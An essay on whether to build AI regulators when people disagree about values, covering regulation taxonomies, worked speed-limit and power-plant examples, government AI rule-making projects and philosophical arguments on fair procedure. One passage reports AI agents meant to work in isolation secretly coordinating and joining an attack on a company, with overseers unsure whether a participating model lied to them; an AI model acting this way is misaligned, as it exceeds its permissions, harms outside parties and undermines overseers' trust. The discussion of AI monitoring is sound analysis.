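# Whether to build AI regulators when people do not agree on values

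## What automated regulation is and where moral choices enter it

Automated regulation is the use of computer systems to set rules, check whether people and firms keep them, and act when they do not. Speed cameras that send out fines, software that picks tax returns to audit, and filters that remove uploads from video platforms each do a small part of this work. AI systems that can read and write text can also draft the rules. They can police other AI systems too, for instance by checking what an AI agent is about to do on a company's computers and blocking the steps that break a rule.

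An automated regulator is an AI system that sets rules, monitors compliance or applies sanctions, alone or together with officials. To do any of this, it needs instructions about how to trade one good against another, such as how much delay a safety check is worth or how many honest people it may flag to catch one fraudster. The objective, weights, thresholds and exceptions that make up these instructions are its value specification. People often disagree about what the specification should be. Whether to build automated regulators despite this disagreement is partly a question for political philosophy, but it helps to know first what these systems do and where someone's values enter them.

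### Three tasks, eight forms

The regulation scholar Julia Black defines regulation as an organised attempt to manage risks or behaviour to achieve an objective the regulator has stated publicly. Karen Yeung, an influential legal scholar in this field, uses the same definition, according to IEET's essay on her work, *Algocracy as Hypernudging*. *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) lists the three tasks of regulation as standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour-modification. With a thermostat, for example, someone sets a temperature, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the boiler switches on or off.

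Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, keeps this picture and asks what changes when computers do the work. She defines algorithmic regulation as a kind of decision system that continually collects data from the activity it regulates, computes knowledge from the data, and uses the result to adjust its own operation (or to prompt someone to adjust it) so as to reach a goal specified in advance. Her taxonomy then makes a two-way choice at each task. The standard can be fixed or adaptive. Monitoring can rely on data about what has already happened, or on predictions from inferred data. And the system can carry out the response automatically or only recommend it. Two options at three stages give eight forms. For cars on a road they look roughly like this:

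| Standard | Monitoring | Response | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Past behaviour | Recommended | A camera records cars above 50 km/h; an officer decides whether to fine |
| Fixed | Past behaviour | Automatic | The camera's software issues the fine |
| Fixed | Prediction | Recommended | Software lists drivers likely to speed; police choose whom to warn |
| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | A limiter slows the car when software expects it to pass 50 km/h |
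| Adaptive | Past behaviour | Recommended | The limit moves with weather and traffic; an officer reviews breaches |
| Adaptive | Past behaviour | Automatic | The limit moves, and software fines whoever broke it |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommended | The limit moves, and software advises police where to wait |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | The limit moves, and software slows the cars it expects to break it |

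Yeung also distinguishes reactive systems from pre-emptive ones. A speed camera reacts to a driver who has sped, while a limiter that works by prediction holds back a driver who has not and perhaps never would have. The predictions may also be poor. Andrews and colleagues cite work by Alex Griffiths and others on public services, where algorithmic assessment of complex organisations did not necessarily make regulators better at predicting.

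The systems in the table range from one that barely counts as a regulator to one that does nearly everything, so an objection to the last may not apply to the first. Even in the last row, people still help choose the values, because Yeung's definition includes a goal specified in advance. An adaptive system that works out tonight's speed limit, for example, does so for a purpose that someone has already given it.

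In *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation*, Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht later reworked the three components as representation, direction and intervention, and applied them to how Uber regulates its drivers. The term "representation" is useful because it draws attention to a step that "information-gathering" makes sound innocent. Before a system can monitor anything, someone has to decide what it will count and how it will categorize people.

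### Where the values are in a speed limit

Take a ten-kilometre road through a town, with 10,000 car trips a day, and a council that is thinking of lowering the limit from 60 to 50 km/h. (All figures are invented.) At 60 the trip takes ten minutes and at 50 it takes twelve, so the lower limit costs travellers 20,000 minutes a day, or about 122,000 hours a year. Suppose the road engineers expect it to prevent one death every two years. Write *T* for the hours lost per year, *D* for the deaths prevented per year, and *w* for the number of hours of travel that the council would give up to save a life. The council should lower the limit if

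*w* × *D* > *T*

With *D* at 0.5 and *T* at 122,000, the break-even value of *w* is roughly 243,000 hours, or 28 years. A councillor should vote for the lower limit if they value a life at more than that, and against it if they value a life at less. More traffic data would make the estimates of *D* and *T* more precise, but it would not establish what *w* ought to be.

So the weight is a moral choice, but whoever set the objective had already made a larger one by deciding what to count. The sum includes lives and travel time but leaves out injuries, noise, exhaust fumes, and the chance for a child to cycle to school because her parents think the cars are slow enough, so a system that optimises it will give these no value.

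Someone also has to choose the speed at which a camera issues a fine. Where the limit is 50 km/h, if fines start at 51, drivers are fined for a moment's inattention, and if they start at 58, the limit is in effect 58 for everyone who knows this. If the system instead predicts who will speed, the threshold is a probability, and whoever sets it also decides how many law-abiding drivers the system may stop for each one who would have sped.

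Exceptions are easy to make for ambulances but harder for a father driving a child with a burst appendix to hospital. A police officer who stops him has the discretion not to apply the rule in his case. An automatic system has only the exceptions its designers wrote down or trained into it. If nobody anticipated a case like his, he is fined, though he may be able to appeal.

The last choice is whose preferences count, which is easy to overlook because it looks like an administrative detail. People who live beside the road want quiet, and people who drive through from the next town want to get to work. If the council surveys only its own voters, it leaves out the commuters, and if it surveys only licence holders, it leaves out children who cycle on the road.

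All of this also applies when the regulated party is an AI system. A company that uses one AI system to monitor another has to decide which harms the monitor should prevent, how suspicious an action must look before the monitor blocks it, how much useful work the monitor may hold up, who may override it, and whether to consider only the company's interests or also those of outsiders whom the monitored system could harm.

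Andrews and colleagues argue that no algorithm is neutral, because its initial default setting and the information available for updating it both matter. They therefore reject the suggestion that programmers should leave out straightforward ethical choices and let the algorithm choose according to context. For example, a system that decides by context whether to excuse the father for speeding must contain a weight that makes his child's burst appendix count for more than the speed limit, whether a programmer typed in that weight or a training process produced it.

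The article *Algorithmic governance* traces the term "algorithmic regulation" to the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who introduced it in 2013 and praised the efficiency of automatically governed spaces but overlooked how such systems take highly contested issues out of politics. A council that buys a traffic system with *w* already built in may never have the public argument it would have if it voted on a speed limit. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, see a similar mistake in the pandemic, when governments embraced contact-tracing apps in the belief that digital systems offer effective and politically neutral solutions to social problems. The apps did far less to limit infection than their promoters had expected.

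### What people disagree about, and what counts as agreement

Two councillors can share the same values and still vote differently on the road. Suppose both would give up 300,000 hours of travel to save a life, but one expects the lower limit to prevent a death every two years and the other a death every four. The break-even value is 243,000 hours on the first forecast, so the limit should come down, and about 487,000 on the second, so it should stay as it is. They disagree about facts, and a trial on the road might settle it. If instead both accept the engineers' forecast, but one values a life at 200,000 hours and the other at 400,000, they disagree about values, which a trial will not settle. They may also agree on every number and still disagree about procedure. One may want a referendum while the other thinks the engineers should decide, or one may reject any limit that a ministry in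 the capital imposes.

In real disputes these disagreements are mixed together. Someone who hates the lower limit, for example, has a motive to doubt the crash forecast. Separating them is still useful, because an AI system that predicts crashes well can narrow the factual disagreement and leave the other two unchanged. It can even sharpen those two, because once nobody doubts the forecast, the people who still object can no longer blame the data.

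"Consensus" is just as ambiguous. In its most demanding sense, it means that everyone bound by a rule accepts it. This hardly ever happens with a rule that binds a whole town, so requiring it would prevent almost all regulation, whether by machines or by people.

Overlapping consensus, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, requires less agreement. People accept the same principle for different moral or religious reasons. One resident accepts the 50 km/h limit because it saves lives, another because it cuts noise, and a third because her faith forbids her to endanger others. That may be enough agreement for a fixed limit, but it is less clear that it is enough for an adaptive one. At three in the morning on an empty road, the resident who cares about crashes might let the limit rise, while the one who cares about noise would want it lower than in the daytime. They agreed on a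 number, but the adaptive system needs an objective to work out new numbers. People who have an overlapping consensus on a rule may therefore still be far from agreeing on a value specification.

Majority support is weaker still, but one can count it. Fifty-one per cent of people can favour a specification that the other 49 per cent find abhorrent. Whether a vote still entitles the majority to impose it is a question about fair procedure, and calling the majority a consensus does not answer it.

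Acquiescence is weaker than any of these. People who acquiesce go along with a rule because resisting it is hard or because they have not noticed it. Acquiescence needs special care with automated regulators because it is what their data most readily show. Data from a camera network can show that 96 per cent of drivers keep to the limit, but not whether they do so because they think the limit is right or because they fear the fine.

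For the decision whether to build, moral consensus means broad acceptance of one value specification by the people subject to it. This requires more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. An overlapping consensus can qualify if it covers the weights and exceptions as well as the main rule.

### Legitimacy

A regulator can do its job well and still lack legitimacy. In the normative sense, legitimacy is the right to rule. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, it is the belief among the governed that those in power have that right. An authority can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. People may believe that a popular despot has a right to rule when he doesn't, and they may reject the authority of a lawfully appointed tax inspector because they think he is corrupt.

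Suppose a company installs cameras on the town's road without asking anyone, works out an excellent speed limit, and starts sending fines. Deaths fall by half. A driver can still reasonably ask who gave the company the authority to fine him, and the fall in deaths does not answer that question. Good results may be a reason to grant authority, and some philosophers think they can largely establish it, but on most views the quality of a decision is separate from the right to make it. Sociological legitimacy can also fail on its own. If the council had authorised the cameras by a proper vote, and residents had come to believe that the cameras existed to raise money, the system would have the right to rule but residents would not believe that it did.

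Governments are held to a higher standard than firms. Ulbricht and Yeung write that the public sector faces "enhanced demands of legitimacy" because only the state may legitimately use coercion. They ask whether it can meet these demands while relying more and more on private companies for digital services and expertise. Customers can sometimes leave a platform if they dislike its filter, but it is harder to leave a tax office or a system that decides welfare claims.

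### What governments are doing in late 2026

Enforcement agencies have used software to sift evidence for years. Andrews and colleagues mention Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which disclosed in 2017 that its software had reviewed 30 million documents at up to 600,000 a day, compared with 3,000 a day for a team of barristers. AI that helps to write the rules is newer. The most conspicuous projects that do this, or something close to it, are in the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Albania. At least on paper, all three are advisory systems, in which the AI recommends and an accountable official makes the final decision.

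*Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (Salon, 2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The news organisation ProPublica learned this from department records and interviews with six staff members. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than twenty minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule should go from idea to complete draft in thirty days. "We want good enough," he said. One staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

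Under the plan, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews the finished draft, and under US law the department, not the software, issues the rule. How much protection these steps give depends on how closely officials read the draft. A staff member recalled that the presenter at a demonstration dismissed most of what goes into the preambles of rules as "word salad". But a US agency uses the preamble to explain its reasoning, including how it weighed safety against cost. If Gemini writes that explanation and an official only skims it, the official will have approved a trade-off that no person made.

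The Emirati design is much more ambitious. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), a report by the state news agency, describes a planned "digital twin" of the country's law. This model would monitor changes in real time, simulate their effects on the economy and society, propose amendments, and link to enforcement and the courts, so it would touch all three regulatory tasks. Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* reports that the white paper nonetheless makes AI an assistant and leaves final authority to human judgement. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said in WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human."

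In September the government also unveiled an AI adviser to the cabinet, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026). The larger system was still in development on 20 November, when Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported Al Hammadi as saying that the government was working on it. According to WAM's account of the white paper, the system draws on "the values of its society", which implies that there is one agreed set. Most residents of the Emirates are foreign nationals, so it matters whose preferences count there.

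Albania made the boldest claim and has since retreated from it. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a "virtual minister" that would manage and award all public tenders, as Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* recorded. Procurement is not strictly regulation, but a system that checks bidders against rules and excludes some of them does much the same thing, and the criteria for a good bid are a value specification like any other. By February 2026 Rama was saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). Prosecutors had meanwhile put the two heads of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a corruption case that included allegations of rigged tenders. Rama had argued that technology has no friends and accepts no coffees, but many Albanians distrusted the project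 because of the people behind the technology.

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers took the decrees that mention Diella to the Constitutional Court. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court rejected the case on 8 October 2026 because the decrees were not acts it could review and the lawmakers lacked standing. The court's reasons, published on 9 November, were less favourable to the government. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges held that Diella is a platform without legal personality, that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. Officials remain responsible for whatever they do through an AI system. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin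 e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court set conditions for any use of AI in public administration, including a clear and foreseeable legal basis, human oversight, and the possibility of suspending the system if someone may have manipulated its data. This reasoning is close to a legal statement of the normative sense of legitimacy, because it means that Diella would have no power to award a contract even if it were incorruptible.

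The system that was to award contracts does not yet exist. When Rama presented a new procurement model in November, he said the government was ready to start building it. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step while people make the decisions. Diella is to oversee technical specifications, spending ceilings and the evaluation of offers, which involve most of the value choices in a tender. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand.

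## The case for building: contested values are already being enforced

Albanian officials were deciding what makes a good bid long before anyone thought of Diella, and they will go on deciding it if the new procurement system never arrives. Regulation works the same way. Governments did not wait for their citizens to agree on what clean air is worth before they limited the soot from chimneys. The case for building automated regulators starts from this fact and runs roughly as follows:

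1. Regulators already trade goods such as health and cost against each other, although people do not agree on the weights.
2. They often keep the real reasons for a decision out of view, where organised interests can influence them.
3. A system with a stated aggregation rule (a method that turns many people's preferences into one decision) makes the trade-off visible, so people can criticise it and revise it.
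4. Anyone who refuses to build such a system because people disagree about values therefore leaves another value specification in force, one that people dispute just as much and can see less well.

The argument compares AI regulators with the present arrangement. Someone who makes it need only believe that the present arrangement rests on no more agreement about values than an AI regulator would, and is harder to inspect. They need not believe that an AI system would find the right values or that people would agree with those values.

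### How regulators decide now

*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) makes this argument using the US Clean Air Act as an example. The Act sets broad goals, such as less pollution and better public health, and leaves the details to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the agency sets a permissible level for a pollutant, it also decides how much illness to accept in order to limit costs to industry. Congress debated the goals in public, but officials mostly decide this trade-off outside that debate.

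The paper finds four faults in this process. A finished regulation tends to stay as it is, because changing it means gathering and weighing all the facts again, even if only one of them has changed. The public often cannot find out why the regulator chose a particular level, since the regulator may never have stated the reasons. Well-funded groups have more influence than people who would have to find the time to organise. The paper's example is "Cancer Alley" in Louisiana, where poorer residents breathe carcinogenic air despite many efforts at regulation. Because people know or suspect these three faults, they regard the rules as illegitimate and are less likely to comply.

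In their commentary, Hofweber and colleagues cite earlier scholarship for these faults instead of measuring them. They also make American rule-making sound more secretive than it is. US agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and give reasons for the final one, and a court can review those reasons. But an agency can give pages of reasons without stating the weights that decided the matter. The council with the speed limit, for example, could defend slower cars at length and never publish its weight. So the second step holds, but more narrowly than the paper suggests.

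### The proposed system

Hofweber and colleagues think that asking a single large language model for regulatory decisions would make things worse, because the public cannot inspect the model, it may be biased, and the reasons it gives may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

One proposal is to build a separate AI model for each group of stakeholders. Each model learns its group's preferences from what members tell it, perhaps through a phone app, as a yes or no, a ranking of options or something more detailed. The system then combines all the groups' preferences using an explicit rule, chosen according to the value the decision should serve, and the result has to stay within the law. A human regulator receives the recommendation along with the rule, preferences and facts behind it. She can reject it, though under the proposal she might then have to publish her reasons. If scientists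 later discover that a pollutant is more harmful than they thought, the system redoes the calculation and alerts her that the old decision is no longer supported.

The proposed system would be advisory. According to the paper, nobody has built one to help with regulation, and it reports no prototype or trial. For collecting preferences, it cites existing tools for direct democracy, such as CONSUL, Decidim and the Stadtidee project in Aarau. These tools show that people will share their views online, but not that a model can faithfully represent a group on a question its members have never considered.

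The explanation that comes with a recommendation also traces it back only as far as the preference models. If residents ask why "their" model ranked jobs above clean air, the answer may lie in a trained network as opaque as the chatbot that the authors reject. And someone has to define the groups. If the residents of a polluted district form one group, their model represents people who all want the pollution gone. If the agency groups them with everyone else in the county, they may become a small minority within that group before the aggregation rule even applies.

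### Five power plants

The paper illustrates aggregation with polluting power plants that must go either all in one neighbourhood or evenly across several. It gives no numbers, but with five plants and five districts of 100 people each, for example, either one district, Eastside, gets all five plants or each district gets one.

In a majority vote, the 400 people outside Eastside vote to put the plants together, because they would rather have no plant than one. The 100 people in Eastside vote to spread them, because they would rather have one plant than five. Eastside loses by 400 to 100.

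The votes could instead be weighted by how much worse the other option would be for each voter. Assume first that harm is proportional to the number of plants, so each plant does one unit of harm to every resident of its district. Spreading the plants would do one unit of harm to each of the 400 outsiders, so their votes have a total weight of 400. Putting the plants together would do four extra units of harm to each of the 100 Eastsiders (five instead of one), so their votes also total 400 and the result is a tie.

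Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the number of plants, perhaps because lungs can cope with only a little smoke. One plant still does one unit of harm, but five do 25, so each Eastsider now has 24 units at stake. That makes 2,400 in all, which exceeds the outsiders' weight of 400, still unchanged, so the plants are spread out.

| Aggregation rule | Weight for putting them together | Weight for spreading them | Outcome |
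|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 400 | 100 | All five in Eastside |
| Weighting by harm, proportional to the number of plants | 400 | 400 | Tie |
| Weighting by harm, growing with the square | 400 | 2,400 | One in each district |

More generally, if *n* plants do *n*<sup>*p*</sup> units of harm, Eastside's weight is 100 × (5<sup>*p*</sup> − 1), and spreading wins only when *p* is greater than 1. For some harms, *p* may well be less than 1. The first plant probably does most of the damage to a view, for instance. If harm grows with the square root of the number of plants, Eastside has a weight of only about 124 and loses again.

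Hofweber and colleagues describe weighting by harm as the rule that favours fairness and gives more voice to those who would be worst off. It does give Eastsiders more voice than a majority vote does, but it protects them only when harm rises steeply enough. The rule picks the option with the least total harm, and a large harm to a few people can total less than a small harm to many. Protecting the worst off in every case requires a different rule, such as picking the option under which the worst-off person does best. That rule spreads the plants however steeply harm rises, since one plant is better than five.

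Weighting by harm also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the tied case, Eastside would win if its residents overstated their harm by one per cent, and the outsiders could do the same. An agency could check such claims against medical data, but only for harms that doctors can measure.

Still, the example illustrates the benefit claimed in the third step of the argument. When an official assigns five plants to the Eastside today, a resident may learn only that the site was suitable. If she can see the rule and the figures, she can tell whether she lost because each person counted equally or because somebody assumed that the fifth plant does no more harm than the first. She can use evidence to challenge that assumption, which is partly factual, and she can ask her representatives to change the moral choice to count everyone equally.

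### Who chooses the rule

This example also suggests the main objection, which is that choosing the rule means making the same disputed moral choice. All 500 people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the rule, because it determines where the plants go. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, does not settle which rule they should use. Arrow's theorem even shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

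This choice is easy to make without noticing. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three language models the ratings of two people who had to choose one of five options together. In the main cases, adding up the ratings favoured one option, while protecting the less satisfied person favoured another. When the prompt did not specify who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. Each model applied either rule perfectly when told which one to use. But when the users left the choice to the models, different models leaned towards different outcomes.

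Two people choosing among five options is very different from a region choosing where to put power plants. But the result supports Hofweber and colleagues' distrust of a single model, because an official who asks one for "a fair compromise" may delegate a moral choice to it without knowing. Du also found that a simple instruction made a large difference. When users said the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost never committed to an option. They set out which option each approach would favour and asked the users to choose.

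Hofweber and colleagues reply to the objection that the system would work within legislation. Elected representatives have already decided what the regulation is for, and the aggregation rule only has to suit that aim. On this view, the moral choice belongs to the legislature, which had the right to make it.

The strength of the reply depends on the statute. Sometimes a legislature does decide how much weight a value gets. *Regulating by Robot*, by the legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2017), notes that the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets air quality standards. An AI system that traded health against cost in setting those standards would break the law, no matter how many stakeholders favored the trade-off. Even under that rule, the agency has to decide how much illness is acceptable.

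Other statutes are far less specific, and American courts have upheld laws whose only explicit instruction to an agency was to act in the public interest. That instruction may be enough to make a delegation legal, but the agency cannot use it to decide what to do with the five plants, since defenders of each rule would say that theirs serves the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr concede in a footnote that officials may find it hard to agree on an algorithm's objectives. They quote the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's observation that agreement on generalities "rarely translates into consensus" about how agencies should implement a policy.

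So the reply works only where the legislature has made the choice. Legislators often leave a choice open because they could not agree on it, so the reply probably fails in many of the cases that matter here. A defender of the system can then answer that the objection also applies to today's human regulators, who count people in some way when they choose a site, whether or not they can say how. This is a good answer, but it is also a large concession, because the system then only shows people what they disagree about and no longer settles the disagreement.

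Making contested values explicit may not always help. Residents who support the same speed limit for different reasons might quarrel if they had to agree on how much weight to give noise. Lobbyists would also have more to gain. An industry group now has to win one regulation at a time, but by shaping an aggregation rule that an agency uses repeatedly, it could influence many regulations at once. The rule would at least be public, which makes it harder to bend unnoticed. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, an essay on American agencies' use of AI, argues more broadly that the benefits depend on whether AI merely reinforces existing hierarchies or works within carefully structured and evaluated legal frameworks.

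An explicit rule may also protect weaker groups less than an opaque process would. *Fair Agents* (2026), a paper on systems that personalise recommendations, cites a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues between formal aggregation and mediation by language models. Mediation could favour marginalised groups, while aggregation tended to maximise overall utility. The comparison does not show that regulation works the same way, but if it does, Eastside might do better under a mediator that nobody can inspect. An agency could avoid this problem by deliberately choosing a rule that protects the worst off.

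The fourth step also leaves out the possibility that an agency could expose its trade-offs by publishing its weights without using AI. The speed-limit calculation is short, and US agencies already carry out benefit-cost analyses before important actions. Refusing to build an automated regulator therefore means keeping a hidden specification only if the agency would not otherwise publish one, or if AI does something that a published formula cannot, such as taking in the views of 50,000 people or redoing the analysis whenever a fact changes. Those may be advantages, but they are advantages of cost and scale, and an agency that dislikes scrutiny can avoid it with or without AI.

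### Machines compared with actual officials

Coglianese and Lehr defend machine learning in government mainly because it could make decisions more accurate. They give the example of a US agency that oversees thousands of miles of oil, gas and chemical pipelines with few inspectors. The agency has explored predicting accidents with traditional regression, in which analysts choose a dozen or so variables in advance. A machine-learning system could search hundreds of variables, from the operators' tax returns to the make-up of their workforce, for patterns that predict a leak. It could then direct inspectors to the riskiest sections, or shut a section down remotely before it fails.

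Coglianese and Lehr admit that people would lose some control. The analysts would no longer choose which variables matter, and they could not readily explain why the system shut one section and not another. But officials would still have to state the goal, because this kind of algorithm needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. That requirement is the core of their legal argument. Under the US Constitution, Congress can let an agency make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle". Coglianese and Lehr argue that if courts accept "the public interest" as intelligible, they should certainly accept a goal precise enough to program.

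Writing rules takes more than prediction, and the paper describes how an agency might automate part of it. Suppose the workplace safety agency is considering several versions of a regulation. Programmers build a simulation in which artificial employers try to maximise their profits, and use machine learning to work out how they would respond to each version. The software then selects the version that best meets the agency's goal. According to the paper, there will seldom be enough data for this, because nobody has observed how firms behave under a rule that has never existed.

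They also limit their claim, writing that machine learning can inform society's most consequential regulatory decisions but not determine them, because those decisions involve value judgements that will resist being turned into an objective function. In 2017 this limit was a technical barrier as well as a recommendation, but a language model can now draft a rule on a contested question, and a justification for it, without anyone having written down an objective function. The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini relies on this ability. The legal argument is also weaker for such a system, because an official can get a draft by asking for one in a single vague sentence.

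The remaining comparison is between machines and the people they would assist or replace. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point to well-documented errors and biases in human judgement and group decisions, which have at times led to major tragedies. Coglianese and Lehr add that human reasoning is also something of a black box. A driver can ask why a police officer stopped him, but he cannot check whether the officer's answer is the real reason.

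Coglianese (2021) suggests in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of machine learning might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the status quo does. Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that an agency can meet the demand for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

AI systems should be compared with actual officials, not ideal ones. But a list of human errors does not show that a machine would make fewer. Most of the promised improvement also concerns facts rather than values. For example, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that regulators rely on rules of thumb because they cannot know whether a regulation will work, and that AI might predict the results more reliably. Better predictions would not settle which weight the council should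 choose.

Coglianese and Lehr also observe that democracy is itself an algorithm, namely majority rule, and that legislatures surround it with procedures as complex and counterintuitive as any software. This is a useful reply to people who think algorithms have no place in government. It does less to justify any particular algorithm, because people vote in elections but may have had no say in a model that scores them.

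### Too many agents to watch

Another argument for building AI regulators is that automated firms act faster than officials can follow, so regulators may have to automate too. Coglianese and Lehr imagine financial regulators adjusting the rules of electronic trading in real time. In their summary of the paper, The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, they suggest that automation might be "even essential" for overseeing high-speed trading.

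AI agents have made this argument more pressing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report for the research nonprofit METR that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

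Reading every message and file, at one minute each, would take one person 146 eight-hour days. The three investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them. The incident is therefore good evidence that people cannot keep up unaided, but much weaker evidence that today's AI systems can do the job for them.

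We also learn little from this example about who should choose the values. Hardly anyone thinks that AI agents should be free to break into another company's computers, so a monitor that looked for this would have enforced a rule about as widely accepted as any. The problem was that people lacked the capacity to watch the agents.

Monitoring involves value choices, as setting the threshold on a speed camera does, but most of them do not have to be made as quickly as the monitor acts. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. On a strict setting, the monitor stops 95 of the harmful actions and 5,000 harmless ones. On a lenient setting, it stops 70 harmful actions and 200 harmless ones. The strict setting stops 25 more harmful actions but also delays 4,800 more harmless ones, so it is worth using only if stopping one more harmful action justifies delaying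 192 harmless ones.

Coglianese and Lehr call the exchange rate between the two kinds of error a cost ratio, and ask who should have the power to set it. They warn against leaving such choices to junior analysts, who may not realise how far the effects reach. Senior officials could debate the figure of 192 for a month, publish it and revise it later, while the software applies it thousands of times a day. The agents' speed is a reason to automate how the figure is applied, but not the debate over what it should be.

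Unforeseen cases are harder. An agent might disconnect a hospital's server to stop an attack from spreading, and the monitor would have to allow or block this before a person could review it. People can choose a default in advance, such as blocking any action that could interrupt medical care and calling an official. But if waiting for the official is dangerous, every default will sometimes do serious harm, and a monitor that weighs each case might do less harm. In such emergencies, the capacity argument does support letting the monitor make the value choice. But these emergencies are a small part of what regulators do, and they are very different from deciding how much a town should slow its traffic or where a region should put its power plants.

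## The case for proceeding by fair procedure instead of agreement

The town in the speed-limit example can set a limit even if its residents never agree on how many hours of travel a life is worth. If the council votes six to five for 50 km/h, drivers who think the limit absurd still have to obey it, and most would accept that the council had the right to set it. Councils and parliaments routinely make binding law this way, often on far more divisive questions than traffic. If laws that officials enforce don't need moral consensus, an automated regulator's value specification may not need it either, as long as people chose the specification by a procedure they can accept.

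### Waldron's circumstances of politics

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave this view its best-known form in his book *Law and Disagreement* (1999). In modern societies, he argues, people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. He calls these two facts the "circumstances of politics". Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, explains that Waldron modelled the phrase on the "circumstances of justice". Philosophers since David Hume have argued that people need rules of justice because resources are scarce and generosity is limited. Similarly, people would not need politics if they agreed about everything.

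Disagreement creates a need for a fair procedure only when people must also reach a common decision. Waldron (2006) points out in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* that a society can leave the meaning of *Hamlet* unsettled forever. But it has to settle on one speed limit for a road, even when some people want quiet and others are in a hurry.

Waldron takes from Thomas Hobbes the requirement that a decision procedure should settle the dispute that made it necessary, not restart it. This rules out choosing the procedure most likely to produce the right speed limit, because the residents disagree about which limit is right. A procedure picked because it favours 50 will look rigged to everyone who prefers 60. Waldron does allow people to favour a procedure because it is generally good at finding the right answer, whatever that turns out to be.

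He also insists on reasons unrelated to results. A parent, not another passenger on the bus, should decide whether to punish her child, even if the passenger would decide better. In politics, the corresponding reason is that each person has a claim to an equal say. In a passage quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), Waldron calls majority decision a "respectful procedure" because it gives equal weight to each person's vote.

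A councillor who voted for a limit of 60 can believe that 50 is the wrong limit and still believe that the council should enforce it. Similarly, people who lose a vote on an automated regulator's value specification do not have to pretend to share those values.

Waldron was arguing against courts that overrule elected legislatures on questions of rights. His argument carries over to AI because engineers, like most judges, are unelected. But it depends on several assumptions, including that democratic institutions work reasonably well, that most citizens are committed to individual and minority rights, and that they disagree about those rights in good faith. If a majority vote leaves the Eastside district with all five power plants, and its neighbours care nothing for its residents' rights, Waldron's argument gives those residents no reason to accept the result. A company that uses one AI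 system to police another doesn't meet his conditions either, because it has no electorate.

In Latham-Gambi's view, a procedure also has to be more than fair. The councillors could each write their preferred weight on a slip of paper and draw one from a hat. This would be unbiased, but the town would not have decided anything together. Latham-Gambi thinks people should set their moral views aside when choosing a procedure so that all citizens can see themselves as members of a self-governing community. Software that combines preferences could have the same problem as the draw. It might treat every resident's answers impartially and still leave residents feeling that nobody had made a decision.

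### Gabriel's three routes to fair principles

Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, applies these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even someone who had found the truth could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. He considers three ways of finding fair principles.

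One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus and have an automated regulator apply only the principles in that consensus. Within one country, these might be its public principles of justice. Across countries, Gabriel suggests human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

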